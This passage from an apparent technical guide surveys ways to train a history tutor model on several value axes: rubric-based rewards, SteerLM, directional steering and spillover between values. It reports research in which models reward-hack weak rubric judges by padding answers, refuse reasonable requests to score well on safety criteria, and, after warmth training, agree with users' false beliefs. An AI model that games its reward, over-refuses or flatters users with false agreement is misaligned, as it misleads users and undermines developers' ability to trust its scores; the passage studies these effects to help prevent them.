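Asking teachers for a number such as 0.4 probably wouldn't work, but they can choose between real answers. A teacher who would rather give the class answer A is implying a weight above 0.4 on breadth. If the same teacher then picks the plainer answer from a pair with equal leads on the two axes, the weight must be below 0.5. A few dozen such choices would show whether one set of weights fits most teachers. They might also show that the weights should vary, for example with the pupil's age. (Directional Preference Alignment, a method for steering a model during use, lets the user choose the weights instead.)

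Even agreed weights control behaviour only approximately. Training on one value can change behaviour on others, as Arora and colleagues found.

### Scoring against written criteria during training

Rubric-based training replaces the learned reward models with an LLM judge, which checks each response against written criteria during reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted share of the criteria. A rubric for the famine question might contain these four, with weights invented for the example:

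| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that rice exports from Burma stopped | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Explains the war cabinet's shipping decisions | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Uses words that a twelve-year-old knows | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Fault: presents one cause as the whole explanation | 2 | Avoided | 2 |

The response earns 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

Shan and Shao's survey from August 2026 covers systems that apply the same principles to every prompt, use a new rubric for each prompt, or revise their rubrics during training. Technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that developers now use rubric-like criteria in production models, though the reports often give only partial details. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

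This approach suits stakeholder axes in some ways, because a labelling rule is already close to a criterion, and a developer can revise the criterion without collecting new preference pairs. The existing pairs remain useful for testing the judge. But the model produces many thousands of responses during training, and it can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

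In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared both judges with a panel of stronger models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

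At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. In about a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for meeting one. This is a practical reason to split a bundled axis such as Fact/Power before turning it into a criterion.

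A better judge doesn't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. The panel compared answers from the medical model before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

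Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on correctness or avoiding faults. A model can score well on such a rubric by writing more. The evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each training set-up only once. The panel consists of language models, and many LLM judges favour long answers, but that bias would, if anything, have helped the trained model.

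A rubric made from the pilot's axes could easily have the same imbalance. Source, Citation, Completeness and Specificity all reward adding something to an answer, while Misleading and Prescriptive describe faults. It is easier to list the facts a history answer should contain than every way it can mislead.

### Easy criteria and hard ones

Shan and Shao call it "criterion bleeding" when a model does well on one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety. Models also master easy criteria early in training and lag behind on hard ones. A fixed weighted sum can then keep rewarding small improvements in fluency while the model still misses what the user asked for.

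In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of criteria that the model already meets. During training, they estimate what fraction P of the maximum score the model's best current responses reach on each criterion. They multiply the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², then rescale all the weights to keep their total the same. A criterion at 90% of the maximum gets a factor of 0.01, and one at 50% gets 0.25.

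They trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks of writing, conversation, science and health. Average scores were 1.38 to 2.50 points higher than with the best fixed weights, which were either equal or predicted by GPT-4o. Two other methods did worse on average than equal weights for all three models. One let certain failures veto a response, and the other gave more weight to the response's weakest criterion.

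The adjustment can override stakeholders' choices. If teachers give an easy criterion ten times the weight of a hard one, the factors above still leave the hard criterion with 2.5 times the influence of the easy one. Emphasising the hard criterion might help a model learn, but a low score can also mean that a criterion is badly worded or that the judge can't recognise good answers, and then the extra weight amplifies noise.

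In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on one kind of criterion at a time to avoid summing scores across kinds. They sorted the criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics, into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They trained on 4,000 examples and tested on another 1,000.

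| Model | Weighted sum | One kind at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider spread of rewards within one kind of criterion, which makes good responses easier to tell from mediocre ones. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO already divides rewards by their spread. The scores also come from the same type of rubric that the models trained on, so they wouldn't reveal the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The results also depended on the order in which the model trained on the five kinds of criteria, so a developer who avoids choosing weights between them still has to choose an order.

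### Why similar responses teach little about values

Weighting a value axis has an effect only if the responses in the preference pairs differ on that axis. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire the opinions they express. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters throughout training, using 550 questions from the PRISM dataset on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

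Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the sampled Alpaca answers were supportive.

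Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits most but not all of their figures. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a copy of the starting model.

They attribute the generally small changes to a small value gap. In most of the pairs, both responses take a similar stance and differ in length, tone or style. If two responses support a policy equally, their stance adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in the loss. The pair then contains no information about whether support is better than opposition.

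To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured support, DPO shifted a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the labels favoured opposition, which was rare in the model's answers after fine-tuning, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO shifted the model 15 points towards support, and PPO hardly shifted it. PPO had shifted support on immigration by 11 points with the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, so the value gap is not the only factor.

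Ordinary preference data can also change values more than these results suggest. Sun and colleagues found large changes in Olmo's values during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Safety-related values rose in the first stage and fell in the second. Sun and colleagues ranked 265 values instead of classifying stances, and used different data, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

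A school should therefore apply its axes to the example answers for fine-tuning as well as to the preference pairs. If every example describes world events from one country's perspective, preference training has to counteract what the model learned from them. The levels recorded under the labelling rule make it easy to find pairs with large gaps, such as a response at level 4 for breadth and one at level 0.

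Large gaps in only one direction can cause a different problem when the target is in the middle of the scale. If the right comprehension level is 2 and every losing response is at level 4, the tutor learns that simpler is better and may end up answering at level 0. The dataset also needs pairs in which a level-2 answer beats one that is too simple.

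## Attribute-conditioned steering

Attribute-conditioned steering lets a person request the level of an attribute each time they use the model. RLHF and DPO can train a tutor to aim for one comprehension level, but a ten-year-old and a university student may use the same tutor. With steering, a teacher could set a low comprehension level for one class and a high one for the next without retraining the tutor. Neither end of the Schools of Thought axis is better, and the Indian group in the pilot wanted teachers to be able to vary the level.

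The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the desired attribute level in a system prompt. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, such a prompt affected the target values of most models far more than DPO did. Steering methods are therefore worth the effort only if they produce the requested level more reliably than prompting does.

### How SteerLM works

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, wrote attribute scores into the training text, so that ordinary next-token training could teach a model what kind of response goes with each score. The method has four steps:

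1. Train a model to predict attribute scores. Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations, came with human ratings of each response on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven, including quality, toxicity, humor and creativity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They trained a language model to read a prompt and a response, then write the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
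2. Score a larger body of dialogue. The predictor scored Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations and another 348,600 from HH-RLHF, which has no attribute ratings. Its scores also replaced the human ones in Open Assistant, because some raters had been stricter than others.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on responses preceded by their scores.
4. Sample and train again. The model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9, the predictor scores the answers, and the model trains on them with the predicted scores. An answer requested at quality 9 but scored 6 becomes an example of quality 6.

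If x is the prompt, v the list of scores and yₜ the token at position t of the response, the loss in step 3 is

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual fine-tuning loss with v added to the model's input. The loss excludes the scores, so the model learns to write responses that match them rather than to generate the scores.

### A training example for the history tutor

Both rows of this table are invented examples for the question "Who invented printing?"

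| Scores before the response | Response that the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| breadth:4,comprehension_level:1 | People in several countries helped. Printers in China cut words into blocks of wood. Printers in Korea made metal type. Later, Johannes Gutenberg built a press in Germany. |
| breadth:0,comprehension_level:1 | Johannes Gutenberg built the first printing press in Europe. He lived in Mainz, a city in Germany. He made metal letters that he could use again and again. |

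Attribute-conditioned steering uses the second response as an equally useful example of level 0, whereas a preference pair with a target of 4 would mark it as rejected.

When someone uses the trained model, software adds the requested scores to the prompt. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for developers, puts a list of nine scores between the user's question and the model's answer. A teacher could set the scores with sliders and never see the list. Because the list is text, it could also include an entry such as "school:Marxist", although SteerLM's attributes were all numerical.

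### Estimating scores from pairs

A preference pair doesn't contain the attribute scores that SteerLM needs. If a judge says response A is broader than response B, their levels could be 4 and 3, or 1 and 0. If the judges didn't record both levels, the builder has to estimate them from labels that at least show which response has more of the attribute. A "better" label doesn't show this for Comprehension Level, because the better response may be the simpler one or the harder one.

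A reward model trained on such pairs gives every response a score, but *HelpSteer2* (Wang et al.) points out that these scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because training fits only the differences between those scores. The two sets of scores below are invented.

| Question | Response | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | A | 3 | 3 |
| Printing | B | 1 | 1 |
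| Bengal famine | C | 2 | 7 |
| Bengal famine | D | 0 | 5 |

The two sets fit the pairs equally well. In the first, A is the broadest of the four responses, but in the second it is narrower than D. A model trained on either set could learn the wrong meaning of "breadth:3".

Reference answers can fix the scale. Suppose people have agreed that two answers to the same question are at levels 1 and 3 for breadth, and each level corresponds to one point of reward. If judges call a new response broader than the level-1 reference 73% of the time and broader than the level-3 reference 27% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts it at level 2. Writing references for every question takes a lot of work, so a builder might instead train the reward model on the pairs plus a smaller set of responses with known levels. Either way, the builder should check the estimates on other responses with known levels.

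Direct ratings avoid the problem, and Dong and colleagues argue that they also cost about a tenth as much. Their estimate overstates the saving because it counts every pair of ranked responses as a separate judgment, and ranking responses, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did, takes much less work than judging each pair. Ratings also drift more easily than rankings between people and over time. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found could make the scores better calibrated.

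### What SteerLM achieved

Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on 80 varied prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. A version fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attribute scores reached 79.7%, and adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from labeling which training responses were good, so that users could ask for responses like them.

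SteerLM's answers were longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. Twelve human judges also favoured SteerLM, with an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT 3.5, although the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlap. All these models are now long out of date.

These results are about quality, and the evidence that the model follows requested levels is more limited. To test this, the researchers gave it the opening turns of 100 conversations from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and measured the toxicity of its replies with Perspective API, an automatic classifier.

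| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The order is right, but the whole range covers only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the step from 0 to 3 has more than twice the effect of either later step. For humor, the paper describes just two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at level 9, but at level 6 and below it said it didn't know any. A teacher who moved a slider from 3 to 6 might see no change, then a large one at 9.

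Letting users request attribute levels also allows misuse, since a user could ask for a toxic answer. Dong and colleagues suggest giving users control over only some attributes. A school could let teachers choose the comprehension level and the school of thought while keeping accuracy fixed at the highest level.

### What SteerLM 2.0 changed

The original training never checks whether a response matches the request. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds this check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

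P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

On the right, P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary model writes response y, and P(a | x, y) is the attribute predictor's probability that y has the requested scores a. Their product gives the ideal probability of writing y when someone requests a. A response should therefore be likely if it is both a natural answer and a good match for the requested scores.

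Nobody can compute this for every possible response, so the method samples ten per prompt and calculates each one's share of the ideal probability. Suppose there are only three possible responses to a request for breadth 4, and the ordinary and steered models both assign all three the same probability.

| Response | Predicted chance of breadth 4 | Ideal share | Current share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
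| Covers every major region | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 |
| Leaves one out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Covers one country | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |

Training raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the differences. Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of this training on 20,000 prompts, starting from a SteerLM version of Llama 3 70B.

SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT Bench, a test of multi-part instructions, compared with 8.17 for the original method. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 8.13, and a repeated form of DPO scored 8.09. The advantage is small, and the researchers also used MT Bench to choose which version of a model to keep. SteerLM 2.0 did slightly worse than the original method on three other tests.

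More importantly for a tutor, Wang and colleagues trained and tested it at only one setting, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They did not measure whether it follows requests for other settings better than SteerLM does, although that was the purpose of the change.

### Requesting a direction

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) replaces target scores with a direction in the space of rewards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, represent a user's wish by a list of weights v, one per attribute, whose squares add up to 1. The reward for a response is

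R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …

Attribute-conditioned steering uses the same weighted sum as ordinary multi-axis training, except that the user chooses the weights when using the model, and they can be negative. For example, a user who wants helpful answers with less padding could set helpfulness to 0.8 and verbosity to −0.6.

The same arithmetic works for the tutor. Suppose answer A scores 80 for breadth and 70 for difficulty, while answer B scores 50 and 20.

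| Direction (breadth, difficulty) | R for A | R for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 80 | 50 | A |
| (0.9, −0.44) | 41.2 | 36.2 | A |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 22 | 28 | B |

Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with five random directions, generated 16 responses per direction, and kept the one with the highest R for each direction. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these responses, with the direction written in the system prompt, and repeated the process for four rounds. An ordinary model can't follow a direction before this training, so they used a SteerLM model to generate the responses for the first round.

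On 2,000 held-out prompts, the trained model offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or DPO. The reward model that produced these scores had also selected the trained model's training examples, which favours DPA. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the trained model still did better than SteerLM but only about as well as DPO.

Wang and colleagues' main argument for directions is that a target can be impossible to meet, whereas a direction always has a best available response. For example, SteerLM would accept a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Perhaps no summary that short could be that helpful, and SteerLM's output might then be unpredictable.

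The drawback of a direction is that users can request more or less of an attribute but not a specific level. A teacher who wants comprehension level 2 would have to adjust the weights until the answers were about right, and the same weights might give level 1 on another question. Scoring responses by their closeness to level 2 would solve this, but only for that level. It is also unclear how DPA would represent Schools of Thought, which isn't a quantity. SteerLM's format therefore suits comprehension level and Schools of Thought, the two axes that most need a control, while DPA suits trade-offs such as breadth against difficulty.

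*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) also uses target levels, but adds preference training. It puts conditions such as "Helpfulness: 5" in the prompt, fine-tunes the model on matching responses, then applies a version of DPO that includes the conditions. For the tutor, the narrow answer about printing could rank below the broad one under "Breadth: 4" and above it under "Breadth: 0". A builder who had stored both answers' levels could produce both labels from one pair.

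### Choosing among finished answers

Someone who can't retrain a model can have it write several answers and pick the one closest to the request. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, August 2025) presents a way to do the picking, called few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, a language model reads the definition, five similar questions with scored responses, and all the candidate answers. It writes its reasoning and then scores every candidate. A program then picks the candidate whose scores are closest to the target by straight-line distance.

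Suppose a teacher wants a breadth of 1 and a difficulty of 0.25, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate scored 0.75 on both is √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56 away from the target. Another, scored 0.5 for breadth and 0.25 for difficulty, is 0.50 away, so the program chooses it. If the teacher changes the target, the program can choose again from the same scores.

Adams and colleagues tested the approach on HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt, so guessing would be right about half the time. They compared this approach with describing the target in words and letting the model choose.

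| Model | Target described in words | Closest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Even the best result was wrong on almost a third of the prompts, though the gain from using a larger model suggests that a current model would do better. Accuracy was higher for targets with fewer attributes. When the target covered all five attributes, the smaller models that chose directly from a description did no better than chance.

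Models that chose directly also did badly on targets with every attribute at zero, apparently because they had been trained to prefer high-quality answers. Scoring first largely avoided this problem. This would benefit a tutor, since a model may rate a simple answer as poor even when the teacher has asked for one.

The method can't improve on the answers it receives. If all four drafts describe printing only in Germany, none will suit a teacher who wants breadth. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling often produces such similar drafts.

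### Adding a direction inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes and leaves its weights alone. In the version called contrastive activation addition (CAA), a researcher runs the model on examples with a high level of an attribute and on examples with a low level, then subtracts the average activations:

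d = average(high) − average(low)

The researcher adds a multiple of d to the activations at one layer while the model answers. If each token's activation had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (0.3, 0.4) from an average of (0.9, 0.2) would give d = (0.6, −0.2). Adding half of d would then change an activation of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.4). A larger multiple should strengthen the attribute, and a negative one should reverse it.

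An axis-specific dataset could supply the examples, because one response in each pair has more of the attribute. But if the broader responses are also longer, d will include length as well as breadth. The multiple has no fixed relation to a level, so a builder would have to measure which multiple gives level 2. CAA also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't normally give their customers.

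### The comparison from April 2026

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DPA despite the shared surnames, compared several of these methods on three small text models in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*. They used four pairs of opposites from psychology, such as risk-taking versus risk aversion and intuitive versus analytical decisions. ChatGPT wrote everyday dilemmas with two to five options, and each model had to pick an option that matched the preference named in the prompt.

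Their own method, paired fine-tuning, trains on both sides of a dilemma in the same update:

loss = λ₊ × (loss on the answer for one preference) + λ₋ × (loss on the answer for its opposite)

The table gives accuracy averaged over requests for the two sides. The last four methods were trained on examples of both sides, and the ranges for CAA cover directions built for either side.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
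|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| CAA | 63.3–63.4% | 61.5–62.9% | 76.4–77.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.6% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| DPO | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | 79.8% | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Paired fine-tuning beats the next best method each time, by 1.6 to 5.3 points. On a second dataset, however, it only tied with ordinary two-sided fine-tuning for the Llama model, at 96.7%. The abstract also describes paired fine-tuning's rating of 8.69 for open-ended answers as the highest, but the paper's results include an 8.93 for DPO.

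Wang and colleagues say that CAA brought minimal or negligible improvement, but in their Llama results it looks unreliable rather than weak. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on the first dataset and fell from 71.3% to about 50% on the second.

Training a model on only one side can make it worse at following requests for the opposite side. After ordinary fine-tuning on one side, the smaller Qwen model followed requests for that side 85.3% of the time, but its accuracy on requests for the opposite side fell from 63.5% to 35.3%. For the Llama model, however, one-sided training improved accuracy on both sides.

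This is fairly good evidence that training can work better than a prompt for switching a small model between two poles. It is weaker evidence that training would work better for a tutor, which has to write at an intermediate level rather than pick the option at one end. The paper gives a mathematical argument that training on two opposites also helps with preferences between them, but the argument assumes that the model's loss changes smoothly from one to the other.

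### Requests that the data don't contain

Suppose a pupil who has revised for weeks insists that Napoleon won at Waterloo. A teacher might want the tutor to respond with high empathy and low validation, by acknowledging the effort and correcting the mistake. None of these studies tests that combination, which is hard because training data may contain few examples of one attribute without the other.

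Part of the difficulty is how validation is defined. Arora and colleagues counted affirming someone's feelings as validation, so "That must be frustrating after so much work" would raise both scores. The teacher's request makes sense only if validation means agreeing with the pupil's claims.

Even with clear definitions, SteerLM may not learn to separate empathy from validation. Imagine 1,000 training responses, of which 480 are high on both attributes, 480 are low on both, 20 are high only on empathy, and 20 are high only on validation. A model that relied only on the empathy score would be right about validation 96% of the time, so training would do little to teach it what the validation score means. SteerLM's fourth step wouldn't help much, because it generates responses only for score combinations that already occur in the data.

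SteerLM 2.0 has a less obvious problem when none of the sampled responses fits the request. If the predictor gives three such responses probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, dividing by the total produces shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as in the breadth example. Training then favours the first response just as strongly, although it almost certainly isn't what the teacher requested. A builder could catch this by checking the probabilities before dividing them.

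In DPA, the request would be a direction such as (0.71, −0.71), with empathy first. The scores below are invented.

| Draft | Empathy | Validation | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 49 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 28.4 |

Draft 4 makes the choice clear. Without it, the three rewards are so close that a small error by the reward model would decide the winner. All three methods therefore depend on someone finding or writing responses like draft 4.

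DPA's experiment had a similar gap. Helpful answers already tended to be longer, so Wang and Lin's team used only directions that ignored or penalised verbosity. A user's request for longer answers would fall outside the training range.

Correlations between attributes can change with the dataset. Verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset but were almost uncorrelated in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 paper interprets this drop as a sign that verbosity influenced its annotators less, but the responses also came from more varied models. Some came from SteerLM models with randomly chosen attribute settings, a method that dataset builders could also use to look for rare combinations of attributes.

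Learning to follow requests on one axis may not help a model follow requests on another. In the April 2026 study, models trained on one pair of opposites did best on that pair but didn't generalise well to the others. Training on all four pairs gave more even results. A tutor that follows requests for breadth may therefore still need training examples for comprehension level.

A builder could test a steering method on a new combination of attributes by removing every example of that combination from the training data, then requesting it. Teachers would score the answers on both attributes without seeing the request. The builder should also ask the original model for the same combination in plain words and have the teachers score those answers too.

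## How training on one axis changes behaviour on others

Suppose a school trains its history tutor to show more empathy, and the tutor then starts correcting fewer false claims. This is spillover, a change on one value axis caused by training on another. Spillover can also be helpful, for example if training a tutor to cite its sources makes its answers more accurate. A school that tests only the axis it trained on will miss both kinds.

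### Confounds, conflicts and spillover

Before attributing the change to spillover, the school should rule out a simpler explanation, a labelling confound in the empathy data. The preferred responses may have differed from the rejected ones on another attribute besides empathy. If they also agreed with the pupil more often, the dataset rewarded both empathy and agreement, and the school unintentionally trained on two axes.

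The two values may also conflict, so that no answer can do well on both. A two-sentence account of the First World War can't cover every major cause, so training for brevity will make the tutor's answers less complete, however carefully the school matches its pairs.

Empathy and correction don't conflict in this way, because a tutor can sympathise with a pupil and correct a mistake about Waterloo in the same reply. If the two responses in each training pair also corrected false claims equally well, spillover is the most likely explanation.

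| Explanation | How to check | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling confound | Count how often the preferred response has more of the other attribute | Match or rebalance the pairs |
| Conflict between values | Ask a teacher to write an answer that does well on both axes | Have stakeholders choose weights |
| Spillover | Train on matched pairs and test on prompts where both values are achievable | Add training pairs for the second axis |

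Published experiments rarely separate the three completely, because their training examples usually differ in more than one way.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied a case very close to the school's. Sycophancy here means affirming what a user believes whether or not it is correct. The researchers chose the axis, warmth, themselves. They took 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 conversations with people and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style with the same content. They then used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs, to train five text models on the rewritten responses: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

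The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% on four tests with checkable answers. The warm models made more errors on all four.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.43 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst cases, so the average is a better guide to the usual effect.

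The researchers also added personal remarks and false beliefs to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the message contained both an emotion and a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees.

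Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. Both checks suggest that something about the warm style caused the errors.

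GPT-4o rewrote the training data for the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). It was instructed to preserve every fact, and the researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, so the data probably didn't teach false facts directly. Validation is a confound that is harder to rule out, because the rewriting instructions also asked for "Acknowledging and validating their feelings" along with empathy and reassurance. The models were therefore trained directly to validate feelings, and spillover is the best explanation for why they also affirmed false claims.

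Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this link from human conversation, where people often soften or avoid hard truths to be kind. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' original training. The study tests neither explanation. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning for it doesn't avoid the problem. Prompts had smaller and less consistent effects in the three models tested, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. Arora and colleagues combined prompts with DPO and also found more validation whichever value they trained.

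Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. On a broad knowledge test, only Llama 8B got worse.

### Measuring spillover across 66 values

Warmth is only one axis, and researchers already had reason to suspect that training on it would change other behaviours. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for spillover among 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They started with 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from the document, then used a language model and a manual check to remove duplicates and behaviours that were too vague or couldn't be judged from a single exchange.

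Some of the remaining values resemble axes from the CALMA pilot. For example, acknowledging uncertainty is close to Confidence Level, and presenting the strongest case for several views is close to Inclusive. But the list reflects what one developer wants from a general assistant, not what teachers or pupils want from a tutor.

Liu and colleagues built the training data by applying Buyl and colleagues' labelling method to 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, with Qwen-3.6-27B as the judge. They kept a pair for a value only if the judge's probabilities for the two responses differed by at least 0.5. This gave 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, with no pair used twice. The other 17 values had too few pairs for training, but the researchers could still test for them.

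They started with four text models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They used DPO to train a separate version of each model for each value, producing 196 trained models. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same four base models on synthetic answers that demonstrated one value at a time.

The test consists of 11,188 scenarios in which two values favour different actions. In one, a gardener in Charlotte has read contradictory advice about pruning roses and demands a clear yes or no. One action is to give a confident recommendation and say there's no need to consult a local expert. A value such as encouraging independent judgment would presumably favour the other action. An LLM judge scored how well each model's reply followed each value.

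### How the score works

Let a be the original model's average score for value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a′ be its score after training on value v₁. The generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ is below a

Suppose a tutor scores 0.60 for correcting false claims before empathy training. If its score rises to 0.70 afterwards, G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so training closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the score falls to 0.45, G is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, so the tutor lost a quarter of its original score.

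The separate formula for decreases keeps G between −1 and 1. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 gives −0.32 under this formula but would give −6 under the first, and a few such results could dominate an average.

In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, G averaged 0.33 for the value being trained. For the other values, the average absolute G was 0.18, so the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect. Random error inflates an average of absolute values, but each value appeared in about 340 scenarios, so error probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.18.

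### How much of the change is spillover

Direct conflict between the trained value and the tested one can't explain much of these changes. The scenarios pair each value with about 60 others, so the trained value appears in only about one in 60 of the scenarios that test another value.

Labelling confounds are a more serious concern, because the pairs came from ordinary preference datasets. Even when each pair is used for only one value, its two responses can still differ on the others. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a related study of how training data change a model's values, also warns of possible confounders.

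Comparing the experiments gives some idea of how much the data matter. Liu and colleagues ranked the effects of one value on another in each experiment, then used Spearman's ρ to measure how similar the rankings from two experiments were. ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Experiments compared | Correlation of their G scores |
|---|---|
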